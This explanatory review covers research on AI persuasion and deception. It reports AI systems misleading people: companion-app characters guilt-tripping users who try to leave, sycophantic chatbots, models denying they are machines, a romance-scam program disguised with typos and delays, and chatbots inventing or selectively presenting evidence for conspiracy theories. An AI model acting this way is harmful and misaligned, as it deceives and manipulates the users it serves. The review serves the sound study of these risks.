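The idea that information drives AI persuasion comes from an earlier, larger project, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It tested several ways to make models more persuasive in three experiments with a total of 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27%. If a model normally moved people by 10 points, gains of this size would raise that to about 15 points with post-training and 13 with better instructions.

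Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the listener mattered less. The finding about tailoring is evidence against the common idea that AI systems persuade by identifying and targeting each person's psychological weak spots. It doesn't rule out more sophisticated targeting, since a chatbot that has talked to someone for a year could have far more information about her than one with a few facts and a few minutes of conversation.

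Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The methods that made models more persuasive worked by getting them to use more information, but also made them less accurate. Similarly, in experiments by Wen and colleagues, training made answers more convincing but barely more accurate.

In the 2026 experiments, false claims seemed to persuade as well as true ones. Both were about equally associated with how far listeners' views shifted and how much they felt they had learnt. Listeners also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and these ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

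Accuracy varied widely between the AI models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. A system can therefore persuade people without making things up, but a listener apparently can't tell from the conversation whether the system is inventing its claims.

### Are more reasons rightly more convincing?

Claim density could persuade people in two ways. More reasons may give a listener better grounds to change her mind, in which case she is responding sensibly. Or she may use the number of reasons as a shortcut for judging how good they are. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

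The case for the sensible reading is easy to state in terms of probability. Suppose a listener thinks a policy is as likely to work as not, and each claim she hears is independent evidence that makes success slightly more likely. Then

odds after *n* claims = odds before × *L*ⁿ

where *L* is how many times more likely she would be to hear such a claim if the policy works than if it doesn't. If *L* is only 1.05, twelve claims raise her confidence from 50% to 64%, and 37 claims raise it to 86%. More claims can also help without adding up in this way. One person may care about what a policy costs and another about whether it is fair, and a persuader who covers more ground is more likely to reach the point that matters to each of them.

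Psychologists have also shown that people can use the number of arguments as a shortcut. In an experiment published in 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for a compulsory final exam. Students who believed the exam might begin soon enough to affect them were persuaded more by nine strong arguments than by three, but nine weak ones put them off. Students who believed it was ten years away were persuaded more by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. Many of the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies were presumably closer to the second group, since they were taking a paid survey about policies they had not chosen to discuss.

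The success of the inaccurate claims shows that listeners lacked the knowledge to tell them from accurate ones. They may have been using a shortcut, but a listener who could not check the claims would give true and false ones the same weight however carefully she thought about them.

The duration of the effects is slightly better evidence. Psychologists generally expect opinions adopted without much thought to fade sooner. If the AI systems' long, rapid messages had simply overwhelmed people, their effects should have faded faster than those of the human persuaders. Instead, 14% of the AI systems' effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. This slightly favours the view that people responded sensibly, but both remaining effects are so small that the comparison is unreliable.

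The calculation above treats the claims as a fair sample of the evidence, but the persuader picked them because they support one side. If someone who produces 37 claims for a policy could just as easily have produced 37 against it, the number of claims is no evidence either way, though a particular claim may still be informative.

Among humans, the number of facts in an argument has usually been informative. Facts take effort to find and remember, so somebody who can list a dozen has probably studied the subject, and a dozen are easier to find for a well-supported position. An AI system can write 300 words of them in under a second, and language models can argue effectively even for conspiracy theories. Trusting arguments that contain more facts is therefore the kind of rule that Gigerenzer's approach would lead us to expect, one that worked well until the environment changed. The listeners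 in these experiments had not been told that their partner might be such a system, although a long reply that arrived instantly was a strong hint.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by adding true but irrelevant claims to a message while keeping its useful content the same. If the added claims made people more willing to agree, they would be responding to the number of claims itself. Until someone runs this experiment, nobody can say how much of the AI systems' persuasive advantage depends on a bias and how much on listeners knowing too little to argue back.

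### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Some commercial chatbots rely more clearly on a known weakness. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. Most earn money through subscriptions, advertising or purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

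Some users say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving, even though they could just close the app. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half among some of the longest conversations. A tactic that responds to farewells will therefore reach the most attached users most often.

The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user in six popular apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and said goodbye, and they recorded the reply. Characters answered 37% of the 1,200 farewells with one of six tactics. Some tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), some hinted at something interesting that the user would miss, and some wrote as if they were physically holding the user back.

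In experiments with 3,300 American adults, replies that tried to stop people leaving a conversation increased what they did after saying goodbye, such as how many messages they sent, by up to 14 times. The multiple is probably so large because people normally write very little after saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues traced the effect to curiosity and to anger at the attempt to keep them there, not to enjoyment.

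Both reactions make sense between people. When a friend says "before you go, there's something I want to tell you", there usually is something, and walking away would be rude. Objecting to a friend who won't let you leave may also change how the friend behaves next time. A companion app can display the same message at every goodbye, whether or not there is anything to tell.

These tactics don't quite meet the definition of a vulnerability given at the start, because many users notice them. In the final experiment, the replies that kept people talking also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others. These effects were strongest for needy or coercive replies. Milder tactics that arouse curiosity may be harder to recognise. A company that measured only how long people stayed might keep using the tactics. The audit can't show whether the companies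 designed these replies or the characters picked them up in training.

### Going along with a machine

People also give way to a majority they think is wrong. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer, and many went along with the group on at least some questions. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted his method to test whether a machine could have a similar effect on moral judgements.

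The study's 165 participants in Russia considered dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same unpopular answer on twelve of the eighteen dilemmas. A second group heard the answers from a robotic voice that they believed was an AI system. A third group heard the same kind of voice give the answers with a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. A control group answered alone.

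On the researchers' index, where a lower number means more conformity, the group with the actors scored 1.12, the group that heard the machine give reasons scored 1.23, and the group that heard only its answers scored 1.56. Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI system that explains its answers can influence people about as much as a human majority.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this finding. The description of the index is hard to follow, because the researchers derive its baseline from the people who answered alone but treat closeness to that baseline as conformity. No group heard the same reasons from one human speaker, so the experiment can't show whether it mattered that participants took the speaker for a machine. The "AI system" was a set of recordings, so the results concern how people respond to something they believe is AI.

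A very short justification made a large difference between the two machine groups. As with claim density, people may have weighed the reason, or they may have found an answer more acceptable just because it came with one.

### Flattery

Sycophancy exploits people's tendency to believe they are right and to think well of those who agree with them. De Freitas and colleagues link sycophancy to training on users' preferences. In an extreme case, such training led a simulated therapist to encourage drug use.

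In experiments reported in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested how flattery from a chatbot affects people. Participants discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot that either readily took their side or did not. Those who talked to the flattering version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again.

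A list of facts wouldn't have protected these participants, because they were describing their own quarrels and nobody could look up who was to blame. The chatbot also heard only their side, so even an honest adviser in its place might have agreed with them too readily. But a good friend would probably have asked what the other person would say.

Flattery is harder to resist than a companion app's plea not to leave, because flattery is pleasant. A user who feels manipulated by the app may delete it, but one who feels understood will come back and rate the chatbot highly, which encourages more flattery.

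## Do people notice when an AI system misleads them?

Someone talking to an AI system that misleads her could notice that it is a machine, that it has a hidden aim, or that its claims are false, but she can notice one of these and miss the others. A customer of the washing-machine shop knows that its chatbot is a machine, but may not realise that the shop wants it to favour one brand, or that its figures for running costs are wrong. The victim of an online scam might check every claim about an investment without wondering whether the friend who recommended it is a person.

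People catch only about half of other people's lies, even when a researcher asks them to watch for deception. Most of the experiments below test the more realistic case in which participants are not asked to watch for it.

### Noticing that the speaker is a machine

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends someone online, exchanges messages for weeks or months, and then recommends a fraudulent investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether a language model could do the befriending. For seven days, 22 volunteers, recruited mainly through a university, texted two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each. The researchers told them that both partners were people, but one was a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Both partners followed an agenda drawn from scammers' playbooks,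 and on the last day each tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app.

The program succeeded with 46% of the volunteers, compared with 18% for the human partners. Volunteers also said they trusted the program more, and they sent it between 70% and 80% of all their messages.

Much of the engineering went into hiding the program's strengths. The program broke long replies into short messages, added small typos, waited before answering and went offline at night. Each morning it loaded summaries of the previous days' conversations so it could ask about things the volunteer had mentioned earlier in the week.

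According to Realtid's *AI slår människor på bedrägeri*, a Swedish press report, only one volunteer suspected during the week that their partner was an AI system. Gressel and colleagues write less precisely that "some" had brief doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. The doubts rarely lasted. One volunteer asked the program whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed it when it replied that it was typing between work projects. When it forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted this. Levine's truth-default theory predicts this return to belief.

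Asking an AI system whether it is a machine doesn't help if the operator has told it to deny being one. Gressel and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five such questions, 20 times each, after the models had been instructed to keep up a human persona. The models kept it up in all 300 attempts.

After the week ended, the researchers told the 22 volunteers that one of their two partners had been a machine, and 20 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias. That may explain why the clues looked obvious afterwards, but not why the volunteers were right. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the messages must have contained usable clues all along. The volunteers had no reason to compare their partners until they learned that one was a machine.

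The comparison with human scammers is much less reliable. The two success rates represent about ten and four people in a group of 22. The program recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app, and the volunteers may have found one more useful. The human partners had only six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their targets. A university had also told the volunteers that both partners were human, which gave them good reason to believe it.

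People often fail to spot a machine even when they are looking for one, at least in a short conversation. In a version of the Turing test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges chatted by text with a person and a language model for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a young introvert who knew internet slang, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time. When it had no persona to play, they chose it well under half the time. The scam volunteers may have done so much better after the reveal because they had a week of messages to think back over. Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones are probably harder to spot.

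### Noticing a hidden aim

Most people who use a chatbot know that it is one, so an operator who wants to mislead them has to hide something else, such as advertising. Brian Tang, Kang Shin and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers, and tested it on 179 people. Some got answers without advertisements, some got labelled advertisements, and some got unlabelled ones. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly. When they learnt that the chatbot had been inserting advertisements, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

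That reaction suggests the hidden aim mattered to them and they would have wanted to know about it. The experiment had only about 60 people in each group, too few to measure precisely how often people miss such advertisements or how much more they buy.

A hidden preference is hard to detect partly because one recommendation is weak evidence of it. Suppose an honest chatbot would recommend a certain brand to a quarter of its users, and a chatbot working for that brand recommends it to half of them. A user who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the chatbot is biased and then hears the brand's name should raise that to only 18%, because

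odds after = odds before × (0.50 ÷ 0.25) = (1/9) × 2 = 2/9

A researcher who could read a hundred conversations could detect the bias much more easily, since she would expect about 50 recommendations from the biased chatbot and 25 from the honest one. The user sees only her own conversation, so she could reason perfectly about it and still have no grounds to accuse the chatbot of bias.

People notice a hidden aim more readily when it conflicts with what they are trying to do. Many users of companion apps felt manipulated when a character tried to stop them from leaving. The scam volunteers had no similar conflict, because the program sent them pleasant messages for a week before making any request.

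### Noticing that a claim is false

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Over four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the theory with a language model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. The model was allowed to lie in all but one experiment. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

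If people could tell when a model was inventing evidence, the models should have been more persuasive when arguing against these theories than when arguing for them. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against the theory | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
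| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Except for the version of GPT-4o instructed to be accurate, the models were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones. When Grok 4 argued for a theory, more than four-fifths of its checkable claims were false, but it still shifted people's beliefs by about 21 points. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were no better at noticing inaccurate claims.

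Truth did have an advantage in producing large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the misleading model persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while the honest one led a smaller number to abandon theirs. Participants in these experiments started out undecided, so the results may not hold for people who firmly reject a theory.

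The misleading conversations also left a good impression. In the first experiment, participants rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said it told them more that was new to them. Trust in generative AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the model argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against. Participants rated the two versions as about equally biased, but found the misleading one less adversarial. This may be because they had each picked a theory they half believed, so the model that argued for it was partly agreeing with them.

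Costello and colleagues report these ratings inconsistently, however. When they pool the conversations from all four experiments in which the models followed their instructions, the honest version gets slightly better ratings and slightly more trust. The differences are small in either direction, so it would be rash to conclude that lying earns trust. But a participant who relied on her impression of the model would have had little warning that it was lying.

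### Corrections and misleading truths

After the misleading conversations, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had deceived them. Participants then had a second conversation, in which a model rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99% after the misleading conversation, and ended at 10% after the correction.

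People therefore didn't keep believing the false claims once they knew about the deception. But they had held the beliefs for only minutes, and the researchers who corrected them knew exactly which claims were false, which a deceiver outside a laboratory would have no reason to reveal.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut how much it increased belief in the theories by roughly two-thirds, but barely weakened its arguments against them. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard version's.

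The model did this by *paltering*, or misleading with true statements, as the house owner did when he mentioned the replastering. It could pick suggestive facts, leave out context, or place two true claims side by side so that they seemed connected. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

The effect also depended on the model. When Costello and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Users generally can't see a chatbot's instructions or how it responds to them, so they could not have known in advance which model would do this.

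One result suggests that people are warier than you would think from their answers about belief. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After arguments for it, the proportion rose by at most 9 points with any model, and no increase was clearly different from zero. The posts were imaginary, but we would expect something similar from Mercier's account, because people who repeat a falsehood risk their reputation. They may be stricter about what they tell others than about what they privately find plausible.

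### Explanations for wrong answers

An AI adviser usually gives reasons for its answer, and a flawed reason could alert the user to a wrong answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan, who had previously simulated attacks on people who rely on an AI adviser, tested this with more than 200 real participants in *When AI Persuades* (2026). They assumed an attacker who can only choose how the adviser explains a wrong answer, and can't change the adviser's answers or the options on the screen.

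The attacker in the study's model can vary four features of an explanation: the kind of reasoning (such as an analogy or a step-by-step procedure), the kind of evidence (such as citations and statistics or a mathematical proof), the tone (such as neutral, flattering or sympathetic) and the visual emphasis (such as tables and highlights). Participants reported nearly the same trust in wrong answers with these explanations as in right answers with ordinary ones. Most based their trust on the explanation itself, and fewer on the underlying facts or their opinion of the AI system.

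Explanations misled people most when they resembled a competent expert's, with authoritative evidence, a neutral tone and the field's usual type of reasoning. Explanations whose style did not suit the subject were much less effective. People were most vulnerable on harder tasks and in fact-heavy fields such as medicine and business. They were less vulnerable in mathematics and law, where people can check more of the argument by reasoning alone. Participants who were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI highly were the easiest to mislead.

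The main comparison changes the answer and the explanation together, so we can't tell how much people would have trusted a wrong answer with a plain explanation. Fan and colleagues also found that trust on each task depended mostly on the explanation given for that task. Trust fell gradually when people repeatedly caught the adviser making errors and recovered after a run of good explanations, so an attacker who is caught once may only need to behave well for a while to regain trust.

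### Why people don't check

Long before chatbots, researchers studying pilots and other operators described *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. It produces two kinds of error. A pilot makes an error of omission if he misses a problem he could have seen from the information in front of him, because the warning system gave no alert. He makes an error of commission if he follows a wrong instruction from the system even though his other instruments contradict it.

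Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where the person still decides what to calculate and what to do with the result.

They tested the idea in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, using seven questions that have a tempting wrong answer. The best-known question of this type asks for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside each question. Without telling them, the researchers had set it to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with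 a short explanation. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Experiment | No chatbot available | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants opened the chatbot on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. Participants with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers than those without it (77% against 65%), and the number of wrong answers it gave them made no clear difference to their confidence.

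The 80% figure overstates how much people surrendered, because many would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure. This estimate assumes that the whole fall came from questions on which people opened the chatbot, and that those people would otherwise have done as well as everyone else. In that case, wrong advice turned about 27 in every 100 of those answers from right to wrong.

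Using the chatbot was still reasonable. If it was right half the time, people with access to it answered about 51% of questions correctly, compared with 46% on their own. At the rates in the first experiment, it would have had to be wrong on nearly two-thirds of the questions before access to it lowered people's accuracy. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better-informed system can be the best policy. Like believing most of what other people say, deferring works on average but fails against a deceiver who can choose when to mislead.

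Time pressure made people less accurate but didn't change the pattern. With 30 seconds per question, participants who regularly used the chatbot answered 71% of questions correctly when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after every question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% among the others. But they also did much better on a question without the chatbot, so wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with 12 for the unpaid group. The comparison is rough because the baseline is a single question per person, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, and they seem to have made people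 think harder about everything. Few users get such feedback in real life.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents this research as evidence for a third system of thought that influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a wrong answer from a machine one expects to be right, can explain the results without a third system. None of the three experiments compares advice from a chatbot with the same advice from a knowledgeable person.

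Trust in AI predicted vulnerability more consistently than most other traits. In Shaw and Nave's research, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more were more easily persuaded in whichever direction the model argued, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Frequent users may have learned when to doubt these systems, or people who are hard to persuade may use them more.

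### Unfamiliar strategies or ordinary ones?

All of these failures involved strategies that people had met before. The romance program followed playbooks that criminal groups already use to train workers, and Prada (2026) remarks in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* that it did nothing unusual beyond being persistent, attentive and flattering. Advertisers have placed products in films and articles for generations. Conspiracy theorists have long arranged true facts misleadingly, and Fan and colleagues' most effective attack was to sound like an expert. The systems carried out these strategies with a patience, memory and speed that few people could match.

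This is partly because of how the researchers designed the experiments. They gave the systems an aim and, in several cases, a method taken from human practice, so an unfamiliar strategy had little chance to appear. If one had appeared, participants who didn't recognise it could not have reported it. The experiments show that ordinary strategies are enough to mislead many people, but they can't show whether unfamiliar ones would work better.

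Unfamiliar kinds of deception should do the most harm to people and programs that have learnt what to look for. For example, Gressel and colleagues found that a commercial safety filter flagged 98% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and demands for money, but correctly identified none of the simulated romance scams, which at that stage consisted of friendly conversation. Romance scams are not new, but the filter's designers had not prepared it for them.

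## Would a person without biases be safe?

Most of the people misled in these experiments relied on a shortcut, such as trusting an explanation that sounded expert. Suppose someone took no shortcuts. The first number she sees doesn't sway her, nor does the wording of a choice, and she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Economists call such a person a rational Bayesian, because she follows Bayes' rule. When she gets evidence about a claim, she multiplies her odds that the claim is true by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The correct value of this ratio depends on how the evidence reached her, so someone who chooses her evidence can steer her beliefs even though she applies the rule perfectly.

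### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked how far this steering can go if the listener knows the speaker is choosing evidence to suit himself. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants the right verdict. Both know 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

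The prosecutor can't lie or hide results, but he decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs an investigation that settles every case, she convicts 30%. He does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and also three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Implicated | Cleared |
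|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 implicated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She convicts twice as many people as she would after a perfect investigation, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and knows why the prosecutor investigated this way.

The judge hasn't made a mistake in her reasoning. Her verdicts are right in 70 of the 100 cases, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. A perfect investigation would have let her get all 100 right. The prosecutor has gained 60 convictions, and 30 of the people convicted are innocent.

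Bayes' rule also limits the prosecutor. A rational listener's beliefs after hearing the evidence must average out to the belief she started with (here, 60% × 0.5 + 40% × 0 = 0.3). If she starts below the threshold at which she would act, then

highest possible rate of persuasion = starting belief ÷ threshold

If the judge needed to be 90% sure, the prosecutor could get no more than 33 convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that he could not do better with any other form of communication, even one that let him lie, as long as the judge understands his strategy. By the same formula, someone who starts out 1% confident in an investment scheme and would hand over her savings only at 90% confidence could be talked into it at most 1.1% of the time.

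To get close to this limit, the prosecutor has to know the judge well. His best investigation leaves her exactly at her threshold, so a small error ruins it. If she had started at a 25% probability of guilt instead of 30%, the same evidence would have brought her only to 44%, and she would have convicted nobody. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's starting probability.

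The example also assumes *commitment*, which means that the prosecutor fixes his procedure in advance, the judge knows what it is, and the prosecutor has to report the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is roughly true in some real settings. For example, American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, and major medical journals accept only clinical trials registered beforehand.

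A company that runs a chatbot also sets a procedure in advance, through its training and instructions, but users rarely know what it is. This gives the company more power than the prosecutor has, because the limit of 60 convictions holds only if the judge knows how the prosecutor produces his evidence. If the judge wrongly believed that the prosecutor's investigations never implicated an innocent person, the prosecutor could run one that implicated everybody and win all 100 cases.

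### When silence counts against the speaker

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a listener can sometimes learn everything from a speaker who can't lie but can keep quiet, even if the speaker would rather hide the truth.

Suppose restaurants have hygiene grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and can choose whether to display them. If none did, customers would assume an average of 3, so restaurants with a 4 or 5 would gain by displaying theirs. Customers would then know that a hidden grade was 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. Restaurants with a 3 would now gain by displaying theirs, which would lower the average hidden grade to 1.5, and then those with a 2 would display theirs. Only restaurants with a 1 would still hide their grade, and customers would know that it was a 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

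It works only if customers can verify a displayed grade, know that every restaurant has one, know which grades the owner would like them to think the restaurant has, and notice when a grade is missing. These conditions are harder to meet in a sales conversation. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman who shows a customer a chart of one furnace's lifetime costs. She can learn from what he leaves out only if she knows which other charts he could have shown her.

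A chatbot's silence is especially hard to interpret because users don't know what information the system has. Suppose half of all laptops of a certain type are unreliable, and a retailer's chatbot mentions a laptop's repair record only if it is good. A buyer who is certain that the chatbot has the records can conclude from its silence that the laptop is unreliable. If she thinks there is an even chance that it has them, its silence should raise her estimate of the probability that the laptop is unreliable from 50% to 67%. If she thinks the chance is one in five, her estimate should rise to 56%. If she never thinks about repair records, she won't notice the silence at all.

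She also needs to know which laptop the retailer wants to sell. Otherwise, she can't tell whether the chatbot is hiding something good or bad.

Unravelling can't reveal facts that the speaker chose not to collect. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their result still holds if the prosecutor can withhold his findings but not falsify them, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran. The judge would hold his silence against him, so he would report what he found, but nothing would make him run a better investigation. Similarly, a company that never measures how often its chatbot gives bad advice has no bad results to disclose.

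### Choosing among true facts

Suppose an AI system knows ten facts about whether a policy works, five on each side. Each fact in favour is twice as likely to turn up if the policy works as if it doesn't, so it doubles the odds that the policy works. Each fact against halves them. A listener who starts at 50% and hears all ten ends at 50%.

If the system mentions only the five in favour and she treats them as a fair sample, her odds rise from 1 to 2⁵ = 32, and her confidence to 32/33, or 97%. If she knows that the system would have found five favourable facts to mention whether or not the policy works, *L* is 1 and she stays at 50%. She hears the same true facts and reasons flawlessly in both cases, and only her assumption about how the system chose the facts differs.

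Most people would fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *s* be the probability she gives, before hearing anything, to the system being one-sided. A fair system would produce five favourable facts in a row with probability (2/3)⁵ if the policy works and (1/3)⁵ if it doesn't, while a one-sided system would always produce them. Then

*L* = [*s* + (1 − *s*)(2/3)⁵] ÷ [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1/3)⁵]

| Initial suspicion that the system is one-sided | Confidence after five favourable facts |
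|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

If she initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is one-sided, most of the effect disappears, because five facts that all point the same way are a sign of selection. After hearing them, she should raise that estimate to 62%.

If the system was fair, however, she has disregarded most of what it told her. Selection can also be useful when the speaker knows what the listener cares about. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models companies and political campaigners who use personal data to decide what to tell each person. In the model, both sides can benefit, depending partly on whether listeners are wary and how much speakers compete.

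### Products that look good at first

An online shop can learn from its other customers which products make a good first impression but disappoint later. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, worked out when this knowledge helps a new customer and when it harms her.

In their model, a platform offers the customer one product at a time and charges whatever she currently expects it to be worth. Products are either good or bad. A customer who keeps buying a bad one normally notices after a while, but some bad products are *glossy*, meaning that an attractive feature or a delayed drawback hides the problem for a time. One of their examples is mobile games that let players succeed early on.

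The customer knows that some products are glossy, but not which ones. The longer she goes without bad news, the more confident she becomes and the more the platform can charge. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that a product is good, half of all bad products are glossy, and the gloss never wears off. After enough time without bad news, she can rule out a bad product without gloss, so her confidence approaches 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%, which is correct given what she knows. If the platform knows no more than she does, she pays too much for some products and too little for others, and breaks even on average.

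Acemoglu and colleagues then let the platform find out which products are glossy, without the customer realising that it knows. If gloss wears off quickly, a glossy product will soon disappoint her and its price will fall, so the platform has reason to steer her towards something better. She then gets better products than she is paying for. If gloss lasts a long time, the platform may offer her a glossy product even when she would have expected more from another. In the example, she could pay two-thirds of a good product's full value for a worthless one. A wider range of products can then make her worse off, because the platform is more likely to have a glossy one to offer. The platform gains whether gloss wears off quickly or lasts.

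*A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary published by the Brookings Institution, bases the condition on how quickly users discover and correct their mistakes. A laptop buyer will notice an uncomfortable keyboard within the return period, so a retailer gains little by hiding it. A battery that fails after two years is more like a glossy product, because the flaw appears after the return period has ended.

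The customer's only failing is that she doesn't realise what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues say this could count as a bias, but they prefer to think that most users don't understand what digital platforms can find out. If she did understand, she could treat any offer other than the product she already rated highest as a sign of manipulation. The platform then could not profit from its knowledge, but it also could not use that knowledge to help her.

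### The agreeable chatbot

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user even if it has nothing to sell and no particular belief to promote. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a chatbot that only tries to agree with whatever the user has just said. They wanted to explain why some people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

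Suppose a user is wondering whether vaccines are safe, which they are. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. She says either "safe" or "dangerous", with probabilities that match her current belief.
2. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. With probability π, it reports whatever would best support what she has just said, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately.
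4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy π. The user started each conversation 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous, and the researchers counted how often she became at least 99% sure.

A naive user, who assumes the chatbot is impartial, almost never reaches that point when it is impartial. If the chatbot is always sycophantic, she reaches it about half the time. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model with 50 rounds and found that she reached it 44.5% of the time at a sycophancy rate (π) of 0.8. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that the sycophancy rate of leading language models in 2025 was 50% to 70%. The harm comes from a feedback loop in which the chatbot supports a doubt the user voices, making her more likely to voice it again. A chatbot that invented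 evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, did less damage.

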